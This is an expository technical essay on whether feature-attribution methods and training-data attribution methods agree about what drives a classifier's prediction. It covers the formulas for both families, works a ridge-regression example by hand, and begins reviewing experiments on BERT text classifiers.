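# Do Training-Data Attribution and Feature Attribution Agree About What Drives a Classifier's Prediction?

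## What the two kinds of method measure

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as sentences or images, into classes. Modern classifiers have millions of parameters, too many for anyone to work out the reason for a prediction by inspecting them, so researchers have built methods that explain single predictions after the fact. Feature attribution scores each part of one input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) by its importance to the model's output. Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on one prediction. Feature attribution came first. According to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a documentation page for the software toolkit quanda, critics often called feature attribution methods unreliable and hard to understand, and researchers looked for alternatives, including training-data attribution. People now use both kinds of method to find out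 what drove a prediction, but it is not obvious that the two give compatible answers.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier on 10,000 sentences from film reviews to label each one positive or negative, then showed two explanations a user might see for a sentence it got wrong. One is a saliency map, which displays feature-attribution scores by colouring each word of the sentence according to how strongly it supported or opposed the wrong label. The other is a list of training sentences, ranked by how strongly they pushed the model toward that label or away from it.

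If the map highlights one harmless word and the list is full of mislabeled reviews that contain this word, the explanations fit together and give the user a likely cause to investigate. But if the listed reviews have no visible connection to the highlighted word, either one explanation is wrong or both are right about different things. The user cannot tell which without knowing what each explanation measures.

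### Two meanings of "drives"

A prediction depends on the input and on the model's parameters, which in turn depend on the training set. Feature attribution holds the parameters fixed and varies the input to measure which parts of the input matter to the trained model. Training-data attribution holds the input fixed and varies the training set, which changes the parameters, to measure which training examples led the model to make that prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) made the same distinction in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They noted that earlier work explained predictions in terms of a fixed model and did not address where the model came from.

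The claim that the word "dull" drives a prediction can mean that replacing the word would change the output, or that training reviews containing "dull" led the model to its answer. One can easily be true without the other. Han and colleagues started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. A classifier of this kind may respond to "dull" because the training reviews contained "boring" and "tedious", which BERT already represents similarly. "Dull" would then be salient although no influential review contains it. The list of influential examples would also be incomplete, because it ranks the 10,000 film sentences and leaves out the text BERT was first trained on.

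### Scores over the parts of an input

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ with $d$ features, usually the raw score of one class before the model converts it to a probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the main methods in a common notation. The simplest is the input gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly. Many saliency maps display its absolute value. Its known weakness is saturation: where the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that matters a great deal.

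Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the amount of the feature that is present:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient-times-input estimates what a feature contributes compared with a value of zero, assuming the gradient stays constant between zero and the feature's actual value. For text, the model represents each word as a vector of numbers (an embedding). Han and colleagues take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, then rescale the scores so that their absolute values sum to one across the sentence.

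Integrated Gradients drops the assumption of a constant slope. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients scores each feature by taking the average slope of the model's output $f$ with respect to that feature, along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplying it by the distance the feature travels. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over roughly 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

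SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon$ added,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right|\,\right],$$

which removes much of the speckle from raw gradient maps of images. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose inner layers consist of "feature maps" $A^k$ that record where in the image some pattern occurs:

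$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the map and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse picture of where patterns that raise the class score are active.

Shapley-based scores come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all features. The score of feature $i$ is

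$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

the average amount that the feature adds when features join one at a time in random order. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, so KernelSHAP, a widely used version, samples subsets and fits a weighted regression. Someone must also decide what an absent feature looks like. Replacing it with a reference value and averaging over its likely values given the other features lead to different scores whenever features depend on one another.

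Feature-attribution methods can disagree with one another without any of them being mistaken. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature a score of one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes along the path. Gradient times input gives both features a score of 1, which adds up to twice the output. A mismatch between feature attribution and training-data attribution may therefore come from the choice of feature-attribution method or baseline.

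### Scores over the training set

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define a data attribution method as a function that takes an example and a training set of size $n$ and returns $n$ real numbers, one per training example. The most direct way to get them is leave-one-out retraining. With $L$ for the loss (the model's error on an example), $\hat\theta$ for the trained parameters and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without example $z_i$, the score is

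$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta),$$

the rise in error on the test input when the example goes missing. This takes $n$ further training runs, which is out of the question for most models. It is also ambiguous, since training involves chance. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) distinguishes the usual target, the average behaviour of freshly initialized models trained without the example, from the single-model target, in which the initialization and the order of the data stay fixed and only the data weights vary.

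Weighting the training examples makes it possible to avoid retraining. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes giving each example a weight in the loss, where 1 means ordinary training and 0 means removal, so that the output on a test input becomes a function of the $n$ weights. The influence function is the slope of this function, or of the test loss, where all the weights are 1. Koh and Liang compute it in two steps.

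The first step goes from an example's weight to the parameters. At the minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Give example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and the balance is off by $\epsilon g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_i$ with respect to the parameters. The parameters have to move until the gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how quickly the total gradient changes as the parameters move. To first order the required shift $\Delta$ solves $H\Delta = -\epsilon g_i$, and so

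$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

The second step goes from the parameters to the test loss. By the chain rule, the test loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}})}{d\epsilon} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $g_{\text{test}}$ is the same kind of gradient for the test input. In this set-up, where the loss is an average, removing an example amounts to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated rise in test loss after removal is $\frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$.

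The inverse Hessian in this formula measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. One example shifts the parameters much less where the loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat. In a simple model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image with the test image's label look helpful. With it, many of those images turned out to be harmful, so influence depends on more than resemblance to the test image.

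The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction and that the parameters sit exactly at its minimum. Deep networks meet neither condition. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that their Hessians have no inverse, and proposes a method that doesn't need one. The common fix is damping, which replaces the Hessian $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, adding the same curvature $\lambda$ in every direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a further safeguard, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian, never has negative curvature, and becomes invertible once damping is added. As $\lambda$ grows, however, the original curvature matters less, and the ranking approaches that of a plain dot product of gradients. Two teams that use influence functions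 with different damping may therefore be measuring slightly different things.

Even with these repairs, the method is slow. Han and colleagues froze most of BERT's layers and still needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to score 10,000 training examples for a single test input. The method also still only estimates the effect of a small change. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to the randomness of retraining and tends to miss effects that examples have as a group. *MathaMAGICal* describes a newer method that differentiates through every training step and computes the exact slope, provided that the training procedure is smooth.

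The alternatives that need the least compute leave out the Hessian. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) list the formulas together in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. The gradient dot product is $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}g_i$. It is positive when a small training step on $z_i$ would also reduce the loss on the test input. The gradient cosine divides this by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions matter.

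Length matters because examples that the model fits badly have long gradients. Mislabelled and odd examples therefore tend to top the influence ranking for many unrelated inputs. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, correct for this by dividing an example's influence on one prediction by its effect on the model as a whole. Write $\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$, and $\mathcal{I}_{i,i}$ for the influence of an example on its own loss. The two versions are

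$$\frac{\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i}}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mathcal{I}_{\text{test},i}}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}_{i,i}}}.$$

One version of relative influence measures a training example's overall effect by how far the parameters move, and the other by how much the model's losses change. Barshan and colleagues collected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Out of a possible 50,000 different images, plain influence produced 4,869 and relative influence about 26,430. This matters for comparisons with saliency maps because a list of training examples that barely changes between inputs is unlikely to match a highlighted word specific to one sentence.

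Representer scores take another approach. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a network's output, before its final conversion to probabilities, splits exactly into a sum over training examples:

$$f(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\, h_i^{\top}h_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial f(x_i)}.$$

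Here $h$ is the representation of an input just before the last layer, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights (not the damping constant above). The theorem requires this penalty, and it requires training to have reached a point where the gradient of the total loss, including the penalty, is zero. Each training example adds a term to the output. The term is large if the example's $h$ is similar to the test input's and the gradient of its own loss is still large. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes as a limitation that these scores depend only on the final layer's representation, while influence functions take the whole model into account.

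TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, reduces a deep network to logistic regression, a linear classifier for which good leave-one-out estimates have long existed. It replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, so that each example's gradient plays the part of its features. It compresses these gradients with a random projection, applies a simplified form of the logistic-regression estimate, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and finally sets small scores to zero. For a single model the estimate is

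$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q,$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the compressed gradient of the example to explain, $\Phi$ stacks those of the training examples, and $Q$ holds, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An example that the model already classifies with full confidence thus scores close to zero. Park and colleagues judged the method by how well sums of its scores predict the outputs of retrained models.

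### What the signs mean

In a signed saliency map, a word with a positive score supports the class in question and a word with a negative score counts against it. But absolute gradients and the usual form of SmoothGrad discard the sign, and Grad-CAM keeps only positive values.

Training-data attribution methods all give signed scores, but their sign conventions differ. For Koh and Liang, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss, so the example is harmful. Barshan and colleagues flip the sign, so a positive score means the example is helpful. The scores also depend on which label they are computed for, which matters most when the model is wrong. Han and colleagues compute both feature and training-example scores for the predicted label, so a positive score of either kind means support for that prediction. If they had used the true label for the training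 examples, the ranking for a misclassified review would have been reversed, because with two classes, whatever raises the probability of one lowers that of the other. A comparison that mixed the two labels could report perfect disagreement for this reason alone.

Han and colleagues also standardize the influence scores across the training set, so a plus in their list marks an example with more support than average. This is partly justified because, when training stops early, the estimate may equal the true influence plus a constant that is the same for every example.

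Negative scores can be more useful than positive ones. Yeh and colleagues looked at an image of an antelope that their model had labelled as a deer. The training images with the most negative scores for "antelope" showed antelopes together with other animals, and were labelled as the other animal. A saliency map of the test image could not have revealed this, because the problem was in the labels of the training images.

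### Why a comparison needs a translation

For a sentence of twenty words and a training set of 10,000 reviews, feature attribution returns twenty numbers, one per word, and training-data attribution returns 10,000, one per review. The two lists can't be correlated, even if they happen to be the same length, because no word corresponds to a particular review. Han and colleagues call the comparison "not straightforward", and every attempt at it has to convert one kind of output into something comparable with the other. There are four main ways to do this.

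- Look for the salient word in the training set, and check whether the examples that contain it have more influence than those that contain a word of middling salience.
- Delete the salient word from the test input, and check how much the list of influential examples changes.
- Score the words inside each influential training example by their contribution to its influence, which is known as training-feature attribution, and compare words with words.
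- Plant a shortcut in the training data, a feature that predicts the label there but has no real connection to the task, and check whether each method finds it.

Each translation can go wrong in a different way. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, give the example of a test review that reads "great movie, 6/10" and an influential training review with the words "Rating 8/10". A person can see that both contain a numerical rating, which did act as a shortcut in their film-review experiment. But a search for the token "6" in the training review finds nothing and would count the pair as a disagreement. The problem is worse for what they call abstract features, such as the overlap in wording between two sentences, which no single word carries. Deleting a word from the test input avoids the search, but the list of influential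 training examples may then change because the sentence is damaged. An apparent disagreement may therefore come from either method or from the translation between them.

### Shared techniques, different questions

There is an argument that the two families are closer than all this suggests. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that feature attribution, training-data attribution and the attribution of outputs to a model's internal components differ mainly in perspective, and that all of them rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For the two families at issue here, their pairings look like this:

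| Technique | Over the features of an input | Over the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item, measure the change | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Average an item's effect over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Use first-order gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient dot product, gradient cosine |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn |
| Fit a linear stand-in | LIME | Datamodels, TRAK |

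Training-data attribution and feature attribution use some similar techniques. TracIn adds up gradient dot products over the course of training, much as Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between the baseline and the input. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input, and datamodels fit one to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that a technique that works for one kind of attribution is worth trying for the other.

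The two kinds of method can give different answers. A gradient with respect to the input and a gradient with respect to an example's weight are derivatives of the same output with respect to different variables, and in general neither constrains the other. For example, if a linear classifier is fitted by least squares, adding a training example that it already fits exactly leaves the parameters unchanged, because the example's loss gradient is zero. Every feature score for every input therefore stays the same. But the new example changes the Hessian, which changes the influence of the other examples and possibly their order. Conversely, two test images with the same last-layer representation receive identical representer scores, even if their saliency maps are very different.

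Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that methods in different families compute gradients for different purposes. They argue from how the methods work and do not compare scores for the same predictions. They leave it to future research to determine when the types of attribution support or contradict one another.

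## What theory predicts: a linear model worked by hand

Feature attribution and training-data attribution both have exact formulas in a linear model with two inputs, so we can check by hand whether they agree. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses such a model to motivate a method for locating the influential parts of training images. With a few additions, this example shows in what sense the two must agree, and it also produces disagreements in which neither is wrong. The model predicts a number rather than a class, but the formulas apply to any model that is linear in its inputs and fitted by penalized least squares, including one that produces a classifier's raw score.

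### The example

The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$. All the training examples except one lie on the first axis, so they contain no information about the second feature. The exception is a single informative example at $(0,c)$ with label $c$. Let $c = 2$, and let the other examples be $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, with labels 1, 2 and 2. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

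where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights. The solution is

$$w = A X^\top y, \qquad A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Here $X^\top X$ has 9 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because no training example contains both features. With $\lambda = 1$, $A$ has $1/10$ and $1/5$ on its diagonal, and the weights are $(0.9, 0.8)$. The penalty pulls both below their true value of 1, and it pulls the second one further because there is less data behind it.

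The model predicts 0.8 for the test input $(0,1)$, and gradient times input gives the two features scores of 0 and 0.8. Most other feature-attribution methods would give the same scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two methods that pass relevance backward through the layers. All five give identical scores on a linear model with a baseline of zero.

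The plain gradient, by contrast, equals the weights, $(0.9, 0.8)$, so it ranks the first feature higher even though that feature is absent from the test input. Ancona and colleagues call this a local attribution because it describes the response to a tiny change in the input, while a global attribution describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Integrated Gradients scores also depend on which baseline is chosen. With the baseline $(1,1)$, the features score −0.9 and 0, because moving from there to the test input removes the first feature and leaves the second unchanged.

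For the training examples, Bacha and George split the prediction exactly:

$$f(x^*) = \sum_i y_i\, x^{*\top} A x_i.$$

These are representer scores, and each one is an example's share of the prediction. The informative example gets $2 \times \tfrac15 \times 2 = 0.8$ and the others get zero. The two explanations agree here, because the second feature drives the prediction and the informative example is the only one that contains that feature.

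### One table with two sets of totals

The agreement has a simple source. In ridge regression the prediction is linear in the test input and also linear in the training labels, so it can be split both ways at once. Define

$$M(i,k) = y_i\, x^*_k\, (A x_i)_k,$$

the part of the prediction that comes from the label of example $i$ by way of the weight on feature $k$. Since $w_k = \sum_i y_i (A x_i)_k$, adding up the entries for one feature over all examples gives

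$$\sum_i M(i,k) = x^*_k w_k,$$

which is gradient times input. Adding up the entries for one example over all features gives

$$\sum_k M(i,k) = y_i\, x^{*\top} A x_i,$$

which is the representer score. For the test input $(1,1)$, which contains both features, the table looks like this:

| Training example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Example's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
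| (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Feature's score** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

A shop's sales by month and its sales by product are related in the same way. Both add up to the same total, but you can't work out one set of figures from the other.

There is one further constraint. At the minimum of the penalized loss, the weights equal

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i r_i x_i, \qquad r_i = y_i - w^\top x_i,$$

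where $r_i$ is the residual, the part of the label that the model fails to fit. If a feature is zero in every training example, its weight must therefore be zero. A feature can have a non-zero score only if some training example contains it. Bacha and George make a looser claim about deep networks, that a model cannot reliably assign importance to a feature it never saw in training. "Reliably" is needed there. If a network trains by plain gradient descent with no penalty, the weights on an input that is always zero in training never move from their random starting values, and a saliency map may highlight that input anyway.

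### Same feature scores, different example scores

We now replace the informative example $(0,2)$ with four copies of $(0,1)$, each with the label 1. The four copies add $4 \times \tfrac12 (w_2 - 1)^2$ to the loss. The original example added $\tfrac12(2w_2 - 2)^2$, which is the same function of $w_2$. The fitted model is therefore unchanged, so every feature-attribution method gives the same scores as before for every test input.

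But the single example's representer score of 0.8 is now split among four examples, which score 0.2 each. If 400 examples replaced the four, scaled to leave the loss unchanged, each would score 0.002. A saliency map can't show whether the model learned a feature from one example or from hundreds, because the trained model doesn't contain that information.

### Same example scores, different feature scores

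The reverse case needs only a change of columns. Suppose someone records the difference and the sum of the two features instead of the features themselves, dividing both by $\sqrt2$:

$$u_1 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information. Ridge regression depends only on the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so the new weights are the old ones rotated, and every prediction stays the same. Every representer score stays the same as well. The feature scores for the original test input $(0,1)$ go from $(0, 0.8)$ to $(-0.05, 0.85)$. The new table shows where these numbers come from:

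| Training examples | Difference | Sum | Examples' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three on the first axis, together | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| The informative example | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Feature's score** | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Each of the three examples on the first axis still has a score of exactly zero, because its contributions through the two features cancel. Yet together they supply more than half of the most salient feature's score. The examples that taught the model about that feature therefore differ from the examples that drove the prediction. This is a problem for any comparison that looks for the salient word among the most influential training examples.

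Bacha and George instead split each example's score by the features of the training example, which gives $y_i\, x_{ik}\,(A x^*)_k$. This equals $M(i,k)$ when $A$ is diagonal. The rotation makes $A$ non-diagonal, and their version then adds up to −0.5 for the difference and 1.3 for the sum, whereas gradient times input gives −0.05 and 0.85. Features in real data are usually correlated, which also makes $A$ non-diagonal. The features that matter in the test input may therefore differ from those that matter in the training examples, even when every calculation is exact.

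The rotation argument extends beyond ridge regression. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves that logistic regression with a squared penalty makes the same predictions after any rotation of the data. He lists multilayer networks trained by backpropagation as another case, provided that their initial weights favour no direction. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, explain that if the first layer is fully connected and training uses gradient descent, rotating the inputs rotates the first-layer weights in the same way, so the later layers receive the same values. For a single-layer logistic model that starts from zero, *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that the weights rotate with the data throughout training,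 so the gradient dot products that TracIn adds up also stay the same.

According to Ng, decision trees that split on one column at a time are not invariant, and neither is logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The argument also doesn't cover convolutional networks, because their first layer is not fully connected. For a randomly initialized network, the invariance holds only on average over initializations, so a single run may differ.

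A change of coordinates can alter a saliency map more visibly than in the ridge example. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), one network classifies ordinary images of handwritten digits. Another receives the images shifted by a faint picture of a cat and compensates for the shift, so its outputs are the same. For the second network, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference point show a cat as the explanation for a digit. Normalizing the data first would have prevented this for many of the methods, but not for every possible transformation.

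*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes agreement with linear models as a sanity check, because a linear model has a ground-truth attribution by design. That seems right for a fixed choice of columns, but the rotated model has a different ground truth even though it makes exactly the same predictions from the same information.

### Share, influence and removal

So far an example's score has meant its share of the prediction. Most people who ask about influence probably want to know something else, namely what would happen without the example. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give a short derivation of the exact answer. The full weights satisfy $(X^\top X + \lambda I)w = X^\top y$. Let $S$ be the set of examples to remove and $-S$ the rest. Moving the terms for $S$ to the right-hand side gives

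$$(X_{-S}^\top X_{-S} + \lambda I)\,w = X_{-S}^\top y_{-S} + X_S^\top r_S.$$

The weights of the model trained without $S$ satisfy the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$w - w_{-S} = (X_{-S}^\top X_{-S} + \lambda I)^{-1} X_S^\top r_S.$$

The influence function gives almost the same formula, but it uses the inverse for the full training set where the exact answer uses the inverse for what remains. In the example only the second coordinate matters. The informative example has a residual of $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$, so $X_S^\top r_S$ is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. The full matrix has $4 + 1 = 5$ in the relevant place, which gives an influence estimate of $0.8/5 = 0.16$. Once the example is gone, only the penalty of 1 remains, and the true effect is $0.8/1 = 0.8$. The same calculation for the four copies completes this table, in which every figure is a contribution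 to the prediction for $(0,1)$ or a fall in it:

| What is scored | Representer share | Influence estimate | True effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single example (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Each of the four copies | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All four copies together | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

For a single example, the gap between the estimate and the truth depends only on its leverage,

$$h_i = x_i^\top A x_i,$$

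which measures how strongly the model's prediction at a training point depends on that point's own label. The single informative example has a leverage of 0.8: if its label rose by 1, the model's prediction there would rise by 0.8. The true effect of removal is the influence estimate divided by $1 - h_i$, so here the estimate is too small by a factor of five. Each of the four copies has a leverage of only 0.2, because the other three hold the fit in place, and the estimate falls short by a fifth.

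The same thing can be seen by giving the informative example a weight $t$ that runs from 0 to 1. The prediction is then

$$f(t) = \frac{4t}{4t+1}.$$

This curve rises steeply at first and has largely flattened by $t = 1$, where its slope is 0.16. An influence function extends this slope in a straight line back to $t = 0$, so it misses most of the drop. Input gradients have the same saturation problem, and the remedy used by Integrated Gradients would also work here. Averaging the slope of $f(t)$ from 0 to 1 gives exactly 0.8, the full drop.

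Removing the copies one by one follows a similar curve. The prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.75, then to 0.67, 0.5 and 0. The first removal costs 0.05 and the last 0.5, so no single number describes what a copy is worth. Data Shapley, which averages an example's effect over all the orders in which examples could join the training set, gives each copy 0.2 and here agrees with the representer share. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call the general effect amplification. They prove that removing all $c$ copies of an example has

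$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the four copies this is 16, which matches 0.8 against 0.05. Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, where removing two examples changes the prediction less than removing just one of them.

Influence functions can rank examples incorrectly because they underestimate each example's effect by a factor that depends on its leverage, which varies from example to example. Hu and colleagues show a linear regression in which the influence estimate ranks one point highest, but removing a different point, the one with the greatest leverage, changes the prediction most. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose dividing each estimate by $1 - h_i$, which takes little extra computation. They trained logistic regressions on image, text and audio data, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples,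 and retrained. Plain influence typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled estimates followed it closely. The two estimates agreed when there were many more examples than parameters, or when the penalty was strong. A stronger penalty also helps in the ridge example, where raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 36 lowers the leverage of the informative example from 0.8 to 0.1, and the influence estimate then captures 90% of the true effect.

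Rescaling corrects the scores for single removals but not for groups. For the four copies, the rescaled scores add up to 0.2, a quarter of the true 0.8. A Newton step, which recomputes the inverse for each group removed, gives the right answer. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that it is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here, but rarely practical at scale because of this recomputation.

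An example's share of a prediction and the effect of removing it can even have opposite signs. If the label of one of the four copies is changed from 1 to 0.4, the prediction becomes 0.68, and Bacha and George's formula gives that copy a positive share, 0.08. But removing the copy would raise the prediction to 0.75, because its label is lower than what the model predicts without it. The representer formula of Yeh and colleagues, which weights each example by its residual, gives it −0.28. With the original labels, the two representer formulas give the same values, so the results wouldn't show which one a software package had used. A paper that reports an example's "influence" on a prediction should state which of these quantities was computed.

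### What carries over to deep networks

One version of the shared table still holds exactly for a network's hidden units. In the representer theorem of Yeh and colleagues, each training example $i$ adds the term $\alpha_i h_i^\top h_{\text{test}}$ to the network's output. Splitting this term by hidden unit $j$ gives the table's entries, $\alpha_i h_{ij} h_{\text{test},j}$. Summing the entries over training examples gives gradient times input for each hidden unit, and summing them over hidden units gives the representer score for each training example. The theorem's conditions still apply.

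Like the representer scores, this table covers only the last layer, while a saliency map over pixels depends on every layer. If training on an image helped the network learn to detect stripes in an early layer, the table omits that contribution, even though the stripe detector may well determine which pixels the map highlights.

For the whole network, what remains is a relation between slopes. Let $F(x, \omega)$ be the output on input $x$ after training with example weights $\omega$, so that input gradients and influences are both slopes of $F$. If $F$ is smooth enough, the order of differentiation makes no difference:

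$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_k}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \omega_i}\right) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \omega_i}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\right).$$

The left side is how fast the influence of example $i$ changes as feature $k$ of the test input changes. The right side is how fast the gradient for feature $k$ changes as example $i$ gains weight. In the ridge example, both are 0.16 for the second feature and the informative example. So an exact influence method and an exact gradient method must be compatible in this respect, even in a deep network. But this restricts how the scores change, not their values, so a feature can have a gradient of zero even when some examples have great influence. The condition also applies only to tiny changes, so it doesn't cover deleting a word.

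Three features of deep learning limit what else can be taken from the linear case:

- **Non-convexity.** The ridge model has a single best set of parameters. A deep network usually has many solutions, so "the model without this example" may refer to any of them, and experiments have found large gaps between estimated and actual effects. Methods such as TRAK, which put a convex problem in the network's place, give scores that are only as good as the replacement.
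- **Feature learning.** In the ridge model the features are fixed in advance. In a network a new training example can change what the hidden units respond to, and with it the saliency map of an input that looks nothing like that example.
- **Interactions.** Training examples already interact in ridge regression, as the four copies show, but features do not, since each one adds its own amount to the prediction. In a network both interact. Zhang and colleagues note that removing one item at a time misses interactions in either family. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that the size of the squares affected the result, with the main subject standing out only when the squares were large.

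### Disagreements that are not errors

Several natural inferences from these attributions are invalid in the linear model. If a saliency map for a film review puts nearly all its weight on one word but no training review scores much above the rest, the reason may only be that many reviews taught the model the same thing, so removing any one of them would hardly matter. If the most influential reviews don't contain the salient word, the reason may be that features are correlated and that the reviews that did teach the model the word have contributions that cancel elsewhere in the sentence. Changing how the input is encoded may change the map without changing the list of reviews. Two lists for the same prediction may also differ because one ranks reviews by their share of the prediction and the other by the effect of removing them.

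Some mismatches point to a mistake. In a ridge model, the representer scores and gradient times input must each add up to the same prediction, so a difference between the two sums would indicate a calculation error. So would a salient feature that appears in no training example. Neither check transfers fully to a deep network, where a mismatch can be evidence of error only if the experimenter has some independent knowledge of what the model learned, or measures what happens when the highlighted words or the listed reviews are removed.

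## Direct comparisons on the same predictions

Few researchers have compared the two kinds of score on the same predictions of a deep network. Han and colleagues did so in 2020 with two text classifiers. They concluded that saliency maps and influential training examples agree when a model classifies the tone of a film review, but disagree when it determines whether one sentence follows from another. The disagreement is in doubt because one of their two tests can show a conflict even when both explanations are exact.

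### Two classifiers and a check on the influence scores

Both classifiers started from BERT-Base, which has 12 layers. Han and colleagues froze the first eight and trained the last four and the output layer on 10,000 labelled examples. The sentiment classifier got 89.6% of 872 held-out film-review sentences right, and Han and colleagues explained its predictions for 50 of them. The other classifier did natural language inference. It decided whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Its training pairs came from MNLI, a collection of 393,000 pairs from ten genres of text, and it got 84.6% of held-out MNLI pairs right.

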